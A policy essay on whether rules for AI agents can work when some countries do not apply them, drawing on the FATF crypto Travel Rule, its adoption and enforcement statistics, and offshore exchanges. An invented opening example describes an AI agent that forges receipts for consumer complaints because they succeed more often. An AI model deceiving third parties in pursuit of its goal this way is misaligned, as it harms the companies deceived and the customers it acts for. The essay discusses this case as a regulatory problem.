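# Can international rules for AI agents work when some countries do not apply them? Evidence from the crypto Travel Rule and the FATF grey list

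## The question, and how global rules work without a treaty

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser, computer code or a payment account. Governments are starting to write rules for these systems, which differ from country to country. The differences matter partly because the firm that made the underlying model, the firm that runs the agent, the computers and the customers can each be in a different country.

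In an invented example, a French company trains a language model, and a small firm in Panama uses it to build an agent that disputes bills for consumers. The agent reads a customer's email, writes to the phone company or the landlord, and collects refunds through the customer's bank account. The agent runs on rented servers in Malaysia, and nearly all the customers live in Brazil. Then it starts attaching forged receipts to its complaints, because complaints with receipts succeed more often.

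The French company is the developer, the firm that trains the model. The Panamanian firm is the operator, the person or firm that puts an agent to work, and the owner of the Malaysian servers is the compute provider. One company can fill two or all three of these roles, which makes the problem simpler. Here Brazil has the victims and the best reason to act, but none of the three firms is on its territory. Panama has the operator, but no angry residents pressing it to act. All four countries presumably have laws against forgery, but it is less clear whether any of them has a rule that obliges someone to watch what an agent does or to shut it down.

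The operator could stop the agent at once, but earns money from every refund. The compute provider could cut off the servers if it knew what was running on them, but the operator could then rent others. The developer could refuse further access if the model runs on the developer's own machines, but not if it has published the model's trained parameters (an open-weight model) and the operator has its own copy. That leaves Brazil with gatekeepers, the firms on its own soil that stand between the agent and its customers, such as banks and app stores. A government can order these firms to check who they let through.

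The founder of the Panamanian firm may simply live in Panama. But if the founder chose Panama because its rules or enforcement are weaker, that is jurisdictional arbitrage, which means placing or routing an activity in a country for that reason. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to escape a king's tax. Marwala expects developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome to move their work to a laxer one. This is plausible, but the essay names no developer that has done so, which leaves the prediction untested on that evidence. That is a good reason to look at the crypto industry, whose firms have had years to move.

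That industry is crypto. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Since 2018 it has been trying to get every country to regulate crypto businesses in roughly the same way.

The word "arbitrage" covers several kinds of behaviour. A firm may pick a lenient country and break no law anywhere, or it may break the law of its customers' country, by mistake or on purpose. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) distinguishes providers that misread the rules from those that deliberately evade them, sometimes after a regulator has refused or revoked their licence. Deliberate evaders keep their formal presence small, split the group into many companies and route customers through affiliates abroad, so that a supervisor struggles to work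 out which company is responsible for which customers.

FATF standards oblige a country to license or register the crypto companies created there (the home jurisdiction). They allow, but do not oblige, a country to demand a licence from foreign companies that serve its residents (the host jurisdiction). In the FATF's 2025 survey, 37 of the 80 jurisdictions with a licensing or registration requirement had taken up that option. In the other 43, a foreign exchange can sign up local customers without a licence and break no licensing rule, which is a gap in the law. In the 37, the same unlicensed exchange would be acting illegally, but there is a gap in enforcement, since most jurisdictions report persistent trouble finding such firms and enforcing anything against a company with no local office. The same exchange can therefore operate legally in one country and illegally in another. A legislature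 can close the gap in the law with a statute, but closing the gap in enforcement takes investigators and usually a home government that is willing to help.

### Recommendations, reviews and lists

In July 1989, amid alarm over drug trafficking, the leaders of the G7 countries and the President of the Commission of the European Communities set up the FATF to deal with drug money and invited eight more countries to join (FATF, 1990). Its first report contained forty recommendations on national law, the role of banks and cooperation between countries. Governments meant the group to be temporary, and its ministers did not agree to drop the end date until 2019.

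The FATF still has no treaty behind it. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FATF cannot fine a bank or sue a government. Instead, it has a procedure that works roughly like this.

The plenary of all members adopts a recommendation by consensus, and each government then writes its own law to put it into effect. According to the FATF (2012) Recommendations, last amended in June 2026, countries have different legal and financial systems and cannot all take identical measures, so they should adapt the standard to their circumstances. A bank in Kenya therefore has to follow a recommendation only if Kenya has put it into law.

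Assessors from other countries then inspect a country in a mutual evaluation and rate it twice, once on whether its laws match the standard and once on whether the system works in practice. The ratings correspond fairly closely to the two gaps above. A country with a model statute and no prosecutions can do well on the first rating and badly on the second. The FATF publishes the reports. Large countries go through the process too, including the United States, which had its site visit in March 2026.

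FATF (2026) lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, which is a member in its own right, and Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in February 2023. Nearly all other jurisdictions belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group or MONEYVAL in Europe, which endorse the same recommendations and evaluate their own members by the same method. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, the whole network includes 205 jurisdictions, each committed "at the highest political level" to carrying out the recommendations. More than 160 of them apply a standard they had no direct vote on, though their regional bodies take part in drafting it. An AI standard that started among a few rich countries would probably have to spread in much the same way, and would meet the same complaint about the lack of a direct vote.

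The procedure ends with two public lists. The grey list names countries under increased monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) explains that these countries have committed to fix stated weaknesses within agreed timeframes. The black list names high-risk countries, and the FATF calls for extra checks or countermeasures against them. At its October 2026 meeting, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, cutting it from 22 names to 18, as the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list.

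A list with no legal force has an effect only if somebody acts on it, and governments instruct their banks to do so. After the October meeting, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance towards the listed countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). So most of the pressure on a weak jurisdiction comes from private firms in strong ones, which may ask more questions before sending money there. Economists can try to measure how much that costs a listed country and whether it brings real reform.

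### How crypto came under the standard

By 2018 banks had lived with these rules for decades, but it was unclear how they applied to crypto exchanges. In July of that year, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors called on the FATF to clarify by October how its standards applied to crypto assets (A&O Shearman, *Financial Action Task Force Clarifies Virtual Asset Regulation*, 2018). On 19 October the FATF announced a change to Recommendation 15, until then a general provision on new technologies, and added two definitions to its glossary (McCarthy Tétrault, *Financial Action Task Force Defines Virtual Assets and Calls for Further Regulation*).

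One of the new terms was "virtual asset". The opening words of the definition, which Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Mutual Legal Assistance and FATF'S recommendations for virtual asset sector regulation* quotes, describe a digital representation of value that people can trade digitally. Bitcoin is the obvious example. The other was "virtual asset service provider", or VASP. *Virtual Asset Service Provider (VASP)* lists the activities that make a person or company one:

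- exchanging virtual assets for ordinary currency;
- exchanging one virtual asset for another;
- transferring them;
- keeping them safe or administering them, or the tools that control them;
- providing financial services around the issue or sale of a new one.

The activity counts only if someone does it as a business and on behalf of another person. The drafters put the duties on intermediaries rather than users, so someone who holds their own coins on a laptop and sends them to a friend is not a VASP, and the FATF's licensing rule does not apply to them.

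In 2019, the FATF set out the details in an interpretive note to Recommendation 15. Countries now had to assess the laundering risks of crypto, license or register VASPs, appoint an authority to supervise them, and require them to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity, much as banks do. VASPs also had to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer, a requirement known as the Travel Rule. A country that did not want to regulate VASPs could ban them instead.

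The FATF had already published guidance on crypto in 2015. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *FATF Moves to Apply Regulatory Standards to Cryptocurrencies* (2018) that the October change formalised that non-binding advice. That wording is slightly odd, since nothing the FATF issues is legally binding. The change mattered in practice because assessors rate countries against the Recommendations. A country that ignored crypto could now get a bad mark for it, and bad marks can lead to the grey list.

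### Why crypto is a fair test, and where it may mislead

For someone trying to avoid a rule, running a crypto exchange is much like running an AI agent. The exchange is a private firm that sells a digital service over the internet, often in countries where it has no office, and it can move its legal address without moving a factory. The FATF report on offshore providers describes companies whose senior managers, compliance staff and data systems are all outside the countries they serve, and some so spread out that they are not concentrated in any one place. The Panamanian operator could do the same. The two industries have also begun to overlap. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the findings of a summit that the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime held in Vilnius, describes criminals who rent AI agents and move money through stablecoins faster than rules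 can follow. It summarizes what participants reported and does not count cases.

The legal position is similar. Marwala notes that international frameworks on AI mostly serve as guiding principles and that governments cannot enforce them as law. The same is true of the FATF's standards, but the FATF also has assessors, ratings and lists. Firms still seem to find ways around the standards, which suggests that AI principles without those tools would do worse. In its July update on the crypto standard, FATF (2026) reported progress on licensing and on the Travel Rule but "significant gaps" in putting licensing into practice, in identifying who is running a crypto business and in enforcement. The FATF has since decided to review the jurisdictions where crypto activity is significant, with first results due in June 2027, about eight years after the interpretive note.

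Still, lessons from crypto may not carry over to AI agents, though not every difference makes agents harder to regulate. Most people who launder money through crypto eventually want ordinary currency, and for that they need a bank or a licensed exchange. An agent that writes malicious code or floods an office with forged letters may never need such a gatekeeper. An exchange is usually one company or group, whereas an agent has a developer, an operator and a compute provider, and it is not obvious which of them can easily move to another country. A data centre is hard to move, but a company registration or a copy of an open-weight model is not. Crypto has a version of the problem of open-weight copies in users who hold their own coins, and the FATF still counts transfers between such users among its growing risks. Governments also broadly agreed that money laundering was a crime before they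 argued about exchanges, and they have no comparable agreement on what an agent must not do. Finally, anti-money-laundering rules can be worth having even if a good deal of dirty money gets through, because each transfer they stop is a gain, but for some harms from AI agents, a single permissive country might be enough to undo the efforts of all the others.

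## How the Travel Rule works, and why it needs both ends

The Travel Rule began as a rule for banks. It was first the FATF's Special Recommendation VII and became Recommendation 16 in 2012, according to FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*. The aim was to stop terrorists and other criminals from moving money freely by wire, and to help investigators trace those who tried. When a bank wires money abroad, it sends payment instructions to the next bank, and Recommendation 16 requires it to include details of the sender and the recipient in them.

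When an exchange sends bitcoin, it publishes a transaction on the blockchain, the public ledger of every bitcoin transfer. The transaction shows addresses and amounts but no names, and the coins arrive whether or not anyone has told the receiving exchange who sent them. VASPs therefore have to send the names separately, and a regulator cannot tell from the blockchain whether they did.

### One transfer, step by step

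Suppose Amina, a customer of one exchange, wants to send 3,000 dollars' worth of bitcoin to Tomás, who has an account at an exchange in another country. Both countries apply the FATF standard as written. Under FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021), Amina's exchange needs to hold the following and pass it on:

- Amina's full name;
- her account number, which can be her wallet address;
- one further detail, which can be her physical address, her national identity number, her customer number, or her date and place of birth;
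- Tomás's name;
- his account number or wallet address.

The exchange must verify Amina's details, which it normally does when she opens her account. It gets Tomás's name from her and does not have to verify it, but it must check the name against sanctions lists and watch for anything suspicious.

Next, Amina's exchange has to find out where to send the data. A bitcoin address does not show which company controls it, or whether any company does. In 2021 the FATF knew of no proven way to work this out from the address alone in every case. The exchange can ask Amina which company it is and look that company up in official registers. It should then find out who owns the company, whether anyone independent audits its controls against money laundering, and whether it can keep customers' data safe. It does these checks before the first transfer and repeats them only from time to time, so Amina's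 second payment to Tomás should be quicker.

Amina's exchange must send the data before the coins or at the same time, even if it batches the data for many transfers. Tomás's exchange then compares his name and account number with its own verified records, checks Amina's name against sanctions lists and files the data. It is allowed to assume that Amina's exchange got her details right. Each exchange is responsible for verifying its own customer, and neither can do the other's part.

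Countries may set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros. Below it, exchanges collect only the sender's and recipient's names and the wallet addresses or a transaction reference, and they verify this information only if they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The FATF treats every crypto transfer as cross-border, even between two exchanges in the same city. Exchanges therefore cannot use the lighter rule for domestic bank payments, which lets a bank send just an account number if it can produce the rest within three business days.

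In June 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16, which will change the list of details. FATF (2025) announced that cross-border payments above the threshold between individuals will have to carry a standard set of details (name, address and date of birth). The receiving firm will also have to look for payments that have gone to the wrong person. FATF (2026), draft guidance opened for comment in June, extends that check to VASPs and accepts a country and town in place of the recipient's full address. Countries have until the end of 2030 to bring these changes into force, and their exchanges will use the older list until they do.

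If Amina cannot or will not say who is receiving the money, her exchange should not send it. Tomás's exchange has a harder decision when coins arrive without data, because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer. It needs a policy on when to credit the customer, hold the coins or reject them. FATF suggests that it can receive coins into its own wallet and move them to the customer only after the checks. Meanwhile, it can ask the sender's exchange for the missing details. If the sender's exchange keeps leaving details out, Tomás's exchange should raise the problem with it, and escalate the case if the pattern points to laundering.

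The FATF does not prescribe how exchanges should send the data. They can build the data transfer into the blockchain transaction with a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), or use a separate messaging service. Some of these services are closed networks whose members can exchange data only with one another, according to Notabene, a company that sells Travel Rule software. Two exchanges can both obey the law and still have no common channel, so each seems to the other not to be covered by the rule.

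### When the other exchange has no such duty

Countries have brought the Travel Rule into force at different times, so for years a transfer may be covered by the rule at one end but not the other. The industry and the FATF call this the sunrise problem. If Tomás's country has not passed the rule, Amina's exchange still has its duties, but the company that should receive the data does not have to accept, check or keep them.

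Amina's exchange can refuse the transfer. Some exchanges go further and allow transfers only between their own customers, or let them send coins elsewhere only to their own accounts. This is legally the safest course, but it loses the exchange business, because Amina can open an account with a competitor that asks fewer questions.

The exchange can also accept the transfer and add safeguards, such as a cap on the amount, closer monitoring of anything going to that country, or more frequent reviews of the other exchange. FATF notes that it could require the other exchange to comply by contract, whatever the law in that country. That might work for a large exchange whose business the other one wants, but it would be much harder for a small one.

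The remaining choice is to send Amina's name, and perhaps her home address, to a company that may have no supervisor. A leak would connect her name to a wallet address, which could help a thief choose a target. The FATF's guidance therefore lets an exchange withhold the data if it reasonably believes the other side will not protect them. The exchange may still complete the transfer if it finds the laundering risk acceptable and has an alternative procedure that its supervisor can review. So Tomás's exchange may never learn who Amina is, even if her exchange follows the guidance.

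Passing a law in the second country does not necessarily end the problem. In its commentary on the FATF's July update, Notabene argues that the sunrise problem is entering a second phase, in which the other exchange has a legal duty but nobody checks whether it complies. The exchange that does comply sees no difference, because it still receives incomplete data and gets no reply to its messages. Notabene sells software to firms that comply, so it has an interest in saying this, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

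The FATF report on offshore providers describes a large fraud investigation in Nigeria. The country's financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions, worked with partner agencies to trace the proceeds. The money had gone to deposit addresses at several global exchanges, in jurisdictions that had not fully applied the Travel Rule. The investigators could not identify the senders and recipients because the transaction data did not include that information, and the foreign exchanges and intelligence units did not respond to requests.

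The Travel Rule would directly fix only the first of these two failures. An exchange that ignores letters from Nigeria can keep ignoring them after its own country adopts the rule, unless a supervisor there makes it answer. But where nobody had to collect the data, even a cooperative exchange may have had nothing to hand over. The case does not show how often this happens, because the FATF published neither the sum involved nor the names of the exchanges.

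### How many transfers have two complying ends

Suppose that exchanges that comply handle a share *p* of transfer volume, and that sending and receiving exchanges are paired at random. Each exchange in a transfer then has a chance *p* of complying. Both comply in *p*² of transfers, exactly one complies in 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither does in (1 − *p*)².

Nobody has measured *p*, but adoption figures can serve as a proxy. In its July update, FATF (2026) counted 91 jurisdictions with Travel Rule legislation. That is 83% of the 109 that answered the question and 44% of the 205 in its global network.

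| Share of volume that complies | Both ends comply | One end complies | Neither complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Neither figure measures *p* directly, because both count countries instead of money and a country can pass a law that its exchanges ignore. The lower figure also treats every country that did not answer as having no rule, and it includes countries that ban crypto businesses and so have no exchanges to apply the rule. The true share could fall outside the range if a few large exchanges handle most of the volume.

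Police can still get useful information about a transfer when only one end complies. If only Amina's exchange complies, it has her verified identity and the name she gave for the recipient, but no one is obliged to confirm that the recipient really is Tomás.

Because the share is squared, the first countries to adopt the rule gain very little. When 5% of volume complies, both ends comply in only 0.25% of transfers, and one more percentage point of compliant volume adds about 0.1 points to that share. At 83%, one more point adds about 1.7 points. So a country has some reason to wait until others have joined, and countries that have already joined have a growing reason to press the rest to do so.

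In practice, complying exchanges deal with each other more often than they would if exchanges chose partners at random, which raises the two-ended share above *p*². They investigate their counterparties and turn some away, and closed messaging networks keep transfers among their members. Many customers probably also send money mostly within their own region, where the rules tend to be similar. The share cannot exceed *p*, which it reaches only when complying exchanges deal with nobody else.

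At the opposite extreme, every exchange outside the rule deals only with exchanges inside it. The two-ended share is then 2*p* − 1, which is 0.66 when *p* is 0.83. When *p* is 0.44, the share is zero. So when adoption is as high as 0.83, the two-ended share stays between 0.66 and 0.83 however the exchanges pair up, and assuming random matching introduces little error.

But that is an average over all transfers, and the rule exists to catch a small number of them. A launderer can choose the exchange at the other end. If one usable exchange stays outside the rule, the share of illicit transfers covered at both ends could be close to zero, even though the share for all transfers is 0.69. There is some evidence that launderers choose exchanges this way. TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain analysis, told the FATF of preliminary signs that offshore exchanges have significantly more exposure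 to illicit activity than regulated local ones.

Honest customers also move to platforms outside the Travel Rule. After India began taxing crypto transfers in 2022, a significant share of trading moved from Indian exchanges to unregistered offshore platforms that do not apply the rule. The tax seems to have driven the move, so it is weak evidence of how customers feel about the Travel Rule, but the rule still stopped covering their transfers.

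### Transfers with no second firm

Some users keep their coins in what the FATF calls an unhosted wallet, a program or device to which only the user has the keys. If Tomás has one, Amina's exchange has no company to send the data to, and the FATF does not expect it to send Amina's details to Tomás. The exchange must still collect both people's details from Amina and check them against sanctions lists. It may limit or refuse such transfers, or accept only wallets it has assessed as reliable. But there is no firm on the other side to confirm that the wallet belongs to Tomás.

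If Amina first moves her coins to her own unhosted wallet and pays Tomás from there, nobody has a duty to identify either of them or to report suspicious activity. The transfer is visible on the blockchain, but each further transfer between unhosted wallets adds a step between the money and the nearest exchange that has a customer's name on record.

An investment fraud that Nigeria's intelligence unit analysed shows how criminals can use this distance. The fraudsters generated a separate address for each victim, which stopped investigators from grouping the payments. They then passed the money through a web of intermediary addresses before cashing out at offshore exchanges. If those intermediary addresses were unhosted wallets, even universal adoption of the Travel Rule would have covered only the points where the money left one exchange and reached another, not the transfers in between.

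The FATF tried to measure transfers between unhosted wallets but could not give definitive figures, because different companies' data disagreed too much. In its 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of person-to-person transfers called it high, but only 31 of 133 collect figures on them. The arithmetic above leaves these transfers out. If a share *u* of all transfers has an unhosted wallet on at least one end, the two-ended share falls to (1 − *u*)*p*², which stays below one even if every exchange complies.

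Stablecoins offer a partial way round this. A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer aims to keep it equal in value to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Some issuers can freeze their coins in any wallet when the authorities ask, without help from a second firm. Criminals know this, and after one issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodia-based financial conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

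A rule that requires passing on information is useful only to the extent that counterparties can receive it. The same is true of proposals for AI agents, including agents that make payments, to pass identity and authorisation data to one another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that a service receiving an agent from another organisation typically has no basis for trusting whoever issued the agent's credentials and no way to check the chain of authorisation behind it. By contrast, an operator can carry out a duty to shut down its own agent whatever the rules are in other countries.

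## How far countries have adopted and enforced the crypto rules

FATF (2026) announced in July that adoption had risen to the 83% used above, from 73% a year earlier. Both figures come from governments' own answers to a questionnaire, and the FATF does not verify them. The questionnaire branches, so some governments, such as those that have not yet decided whether to allow crypto, may never reach the Travel Rule questions. Each percentage therefore has its own set of respondents, which changes from year to year. In 2025, 163 of the network's 205 jurisdictions replied, but only 147 did in 2026.

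### What the 83% measures

| Survey | Countries with a Travel Rule law | Countries in the base | Share of the base | Share of all 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% | 17% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% | 32% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% | 41% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% | 44% |

If the base had stayed at 117, the 91 laws counted in 2026 would have made up 78% of it. So about half of the latest rise comes from new laws and the other half from a smaller base. The year before, countries passed another 20 laws, but the base also grew, so the share rose by only about four points. The share therefore rose faster in 2026 even though countries passed far fewer new laws.

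The base excludes countries that do not answer and countries that ban VASPs outright, so a few new bans can raise the percentage even if no country passes a Travel Rule law.

The last column of the table, by contrast, understates adoption because it counts countries that did not respond and countries with bans as having no law. Leaving out the 21 countries that reported an outright ban in 2026 raises the share with a law to about half.

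The figure of 109 is also somewhat uncertain. In a footnote, the FATF gives the number of respondents on Travel Rule implementation as 129, and 91 of 129 would be 71%, slightly below the 2025 figure. The FATF does not reconcile the two numbers, but the other 20 may be countries with bans or without a decision, which it also left out in 2025, so 109 is probably the fairer base.

Counting jurisdictions avoids most of this problem. FATF (2025) reported that 99 had passed a Travel Rule law or were in the process of passing one. The same total for 2026 is 102.

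Other figures in the July update have the same problem. The share of countries that have assessed the laundering risks of crypto rose from 76% to 86%, but the number that had done so was 124 in both years. The FATF nevertheless writes in its summary that more jurisdictions reported having done an assessment, although its own count did not change.

The share of countries that had licensed or registered at least one VASP fell from 65% to 58% because the number of countries counted grew from 117 to 130, not because countries retreated from licensing. The number that had done so was 76 in both years. Almost all of the growth came from countries with neither a licensing law nor a draft of one, a group that went from 4 to 18. The FATF most likely put the question to a wider set of countries.

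### Laws without enforcement

In 2024, 17 of the 65 countries with a Travel Rule law had acted to enforce it, for example by issuing a finding or a directive to a VASP. The figure rose to 35 of 85 by 2025, but only to 36 of 91 by 2026.

The remaining 55 countries, 60% of those with a law, have taken no action. The 60% figure is from the body of the FATF's July update. In the summary, the FATF writes "almost half", but the figure in the body is more reliable because it is based on a count. The FATF also describes the results in the body as progress on 2025, which is a little generous because 59% had taken no action that year.

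The FATF's main explanation is that many countries passed their laws only recently and are still setting up supervision, which is surely true of some. But 65 countries already had a law in the spring of 2024. Unless a good number of them have since stopped answering the survey, at least 29 of them have had a law for two years and never acted on it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. In 2024 the FATF found that 80 countries had the rule or were preparing it, and that 26 of them were phasing it in or allowing a grace period. Some set a higher threshold at first, and some let VASPs process the data by hand with a short delay. A law with such allowances is counted the same as one that supervisors already apply.

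Where supervisors did act, they found VASPs that collected poor data, sent it late, or left out certain coins. One country penalised VASPs even though the problems were partly due to incompatible messaging tools. Industry representatives told the FATF that weak enforcement, even in countries with the rule, gave firms little incentive to comply. So by 2024 firms already saw what Notabene calls the second phase of the sunrise problem.

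Supervisors are more active on crypto in general. Of the 95 countries that require a licence, 77 reported inspecting VASPs in 2026, up from 70 of 96. The number of countries taking any enforcement or administrative action fell from 70 to 67.

### What the assessors found

In addition to countries' self-reports, assessors rate each country on Recommendation 15 in mutual evaluations and their follow-up reports, so a government cannot simply give itself a good rating.

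| Year | Countries assessed | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 0 | 12 | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 130 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 138 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 |
| 2026 | 149 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 |

The Bahamas is the only fully compliant country. The share of countries in the top two grades has risen slowly, from 23% to 35%. The number in the bottom two grades has been 97 for three years running. Some countries have left those grades. Seychelles went from not compliant to largely compliant, and Estonia and the Netherlands moved up a grade. But newly rated countries replaced them, including Argentina and Australia (both partially compliant) and Belgium (not compliant).

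These are the ratings for laws, not for results, so even a good one is compatible with very little enforcement.

Many more countries report having the rules than have satisfied assessors. Ninety-one countries say they have passed the Travel Rule, but assessors found that 43 of 149 met or mostly met the criterion that contains it. Ninety-five countries report a licensing requirement, and assessors were satisfied with 59.

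Several things could produce such a gap. The criterion that contains the Travel Rule also covers customer checks and other preventive duties, so a country can pass an adequate Travel Rule and still fall short on the criterion. Many of the grades are also old. Those of the United States, Switzerland and Pakistan date from 2020, and those countries' laws may have changed since. In 2024 the FATF also raised the possibility of "inflated responses to the survey".

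The survey answers appear to be at least careless. Belgium, Brazil, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands all reported in 2025 that they had taken enforcement or supervisory action against VASPs, and in 2026 all four answered no, even though a past action cannot be undone. Officials may have thought the question covered only the past year, or one of the answers may be wrong. The FATF also noticed that some countries reported inspecting VASPs without having licensed any. The grades lag somewhat behind events and the survey somewhat overstates progress, so the true state of the law is probably in between.

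### The countries that hold the market

A simple count of countries gives Vanuatu the same weight as the United States. To address this, the FATF publishes a separate table of its members and other jurisdictions that handle more than 0.25% of global trading or rank among the top 30 for crypto ownership and adoption. The 2026 edition has 69 entries, which together account for about 97% of the world market.

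Of the 69 countries, 55 report a Travel Rule law. By coincidence, 55 is also the number of countries without enforcement. Six ban VASPs outright: Bangladesh, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand are still working on the rule. Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam do not have it.

Of the 63 jurisdictions in the table without an outright ban, 87% have a Travel Rule law. Of the 136 jurisdictions outside the table, 36 (26%) report having one. The rule has spread to most places where people trade a lot of crypto and to a much smaller share of the others, which is the order one would hope for if countries could not all adopt it at once.

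The true number of countries with a law is probably slightly higher than the reported 91. Eight countries in the table, including Australia, Brazil and South Africa, newly reported a law in 2026, but the worldwide total rose by only six. The number of countries outside the table that reported a law must therefore have fallen, from 38 to 36. Governments rarely repeal such laws, so two or more countries that have one probably did not return the questionnaire.

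The countries that lag do so in different ways. Argentina licenses and inspects VASPs but has not adopted the Travel Rule. Colombia was preparing a licensing law in 2025, and a year later reported that it had not decided whether to allow VASPs at all. Vietnam has assessed the risks but taken none of the other steps on the FATF's list. Thailand and Kenya reported the Travel Rule as in progress in both years.

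The FATF does not publish each country's trading volume, so the table does not show how much of the market the 55 laws cover. The share could be higher than 83% if the countries that have yet to pass a law and those with bans trade little, or much lower if one or two of them trade a lot. Counting laws also overstates how far countries apply the Travel Rule. Only 36 countries anywhere have enforced it, so at least 19 of the 55 have never enforced theirs.

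Volume can also mislead, because launderers choose where to send their money. Between August 2021 and January 2025, the Cambodian conglomerate that launched its own stablecoin laundered at least $4 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Cambodia has no Travel Rule, and assessors rated it not compliant in 2021. The FATF warns that a country's place in its table does not indicate the country's level of risk.

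### Bans as a policy choice

More countries now ban VASPs, which Recommendation 15 allows. In 2023, 16 countries (11% of respondents) reported a full or partial ban. The number rose to 20 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. It was still 33 in 2026, and the share rose from 20% to 23% only because, again, fewer countries responded. Between 2025 and 2026, full bans rose from 17 to 21 and partial bans fell from 16 to 12. Partial bans often forbid people to pay for goods with crypto but let them trade it.

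Under the FATF's method, a country that bans VASPs does not have to license them, supervise them or apply the Travel Rule to them. Some governments assumed that a ban would be cheaper than building a regulator. One that tried it told the FATF that a ban takes considerable resources and expertise, and that the hard part is stopping people from evading it. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, reached a similar view in 2023 and added that a ban in one country could push activity into others.

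To be effective, a crypto ban must also stop firms with no presence in the country, and some offshore VASPs still serve customers where crypto is illegal. For the Travel Rule, a ban can be worse than a badly run licensing system, because residents who trade anyway must use a foreign VASP or an unhosted wallet, and the government has no local firm from which to demand records.

The FATF's July update is inconsistent about whether countries enforce their bans. In the summary, the FATF writes that they "have not progressed" in acting against illegal VASPs, but in the body it reports that 16 of the 21 countries with outright bans had taken such action, up from 9 of 17 in 2025. The summary's wording is almost the same as a sentence the FATF published in 2025, when it was true, so it looks like a leftover. The newer count shows a clear improvement, although it too comes from the governments themselves.

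Assessors have rated some countries with crypto bans largely compliant, including China and Egypt. Of the 33 countries with a full or partial ban, however, only 6 have that rating, while 12 are partially compliant, 4 are not compliant and 11 have no applicable rating.

### Why it has taken eight years

- **October 2018:** the FATF brings VASPs under Recommendation 15.
- **June 2019:** the interpretive note adds the Travel Rule.
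- **2021:** the FATF expands its guidance on how to apply the rule.
- **2022:** 30 countries have a Travel Rule law, and 25 are preparing one.
- **February 2023:** the FATF adopts a plan to speed up adoption. That year's survey finds 35 laws.
- **March 2024:** the FATF publishes its first table of countries with important crypto markets. By then there are 65 laws, and 17 countries have acted on theirs.
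- **2025:** there are 85 laws, and 35 countries have acted.
- **July 2026:** there are 91 laws, and 36 countries have acted.

The number of laws rose from 35 to 65 in the year after the FATF adopted its plan. The plan may not have caused most of this increase, because 27 countries were already drafting laws in 2023. The number of countries with a law in preparation has since dropped to 15, then 14, then 11. Even if all 11 finish, the total will be only 102, and further growth will have to come from countries that are undecided or do not answer the FATF's questions.

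Lack of capacity explains part of the delay. The FATF reports that less well-equipped countries struggle most, especially those whose supervision of banks and other firms was already weak. Tracing money on a blockchain takes specialists, and a small regulator may have none. Weak capacity in one country also causes problems for firms in others. According to private research that the FATF cited in 2024, at least 34 countries with crypto rules had no public register of licensed VASPs, which makes it harder for an exchange abroad to check whom it is dealing with.

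But limited capacity cannot fully explain the delays. Australia, New Zealand and Norway have the lawyers and regulators they need, yet all three were still preparing their Travel Rule laws in the spring of 2025, nearly six years after the interpretive note. Ignorance of the danger is not a good explanation either, because 11 of the 34 countries that had rated crypto a high risk and did not ban it outright had no Travel Rule law in 2024. It seems more likely that governments put other legislation first and saw little to gain from acting before other countries did.

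Countries also take time to enforce the Travel Rule after passing it into law. By 2025, 35 countries had acted to enforce it, the same number that had a law in 2023, which suggests a lag of about two years. On that pattern, about 65 countries should have acted by 2026, but only 36 had. The countries that passed the law later seem to have been less willing or less able to apply it.

If a standard for AI agents spread at this pace from the end of 2026, about 36 countries would be enforcing it in 2034. That may be optimistic, because the FATF already had its assessors and lists in 2018.

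## How crypto firms moved, and how customers' countries responded

Countries adopted the crypto rules at different speeds, which gave exchanges and their customers years to use the gaps. People say that business "moved offshore" when a firm puts its legal home in another country, when customers leave a local firm for a foreign one, or when a firm keeps its local office but books its customers to an affiliate abroad. Each calls for a different response. If customers leave, regulators can still inspect the local exchanges, but those exchanges have less and less information about what residents are trading. If a firm books its customers abroad, its local office stays open, but the staff can tell investigators that another company holds the records.

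### A legal home in Seychelles

Aux Cayes Fintech, a company based in Seychelles, runs OKX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty in New York to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. It agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of about $84.4 million, more than $504 million in all.

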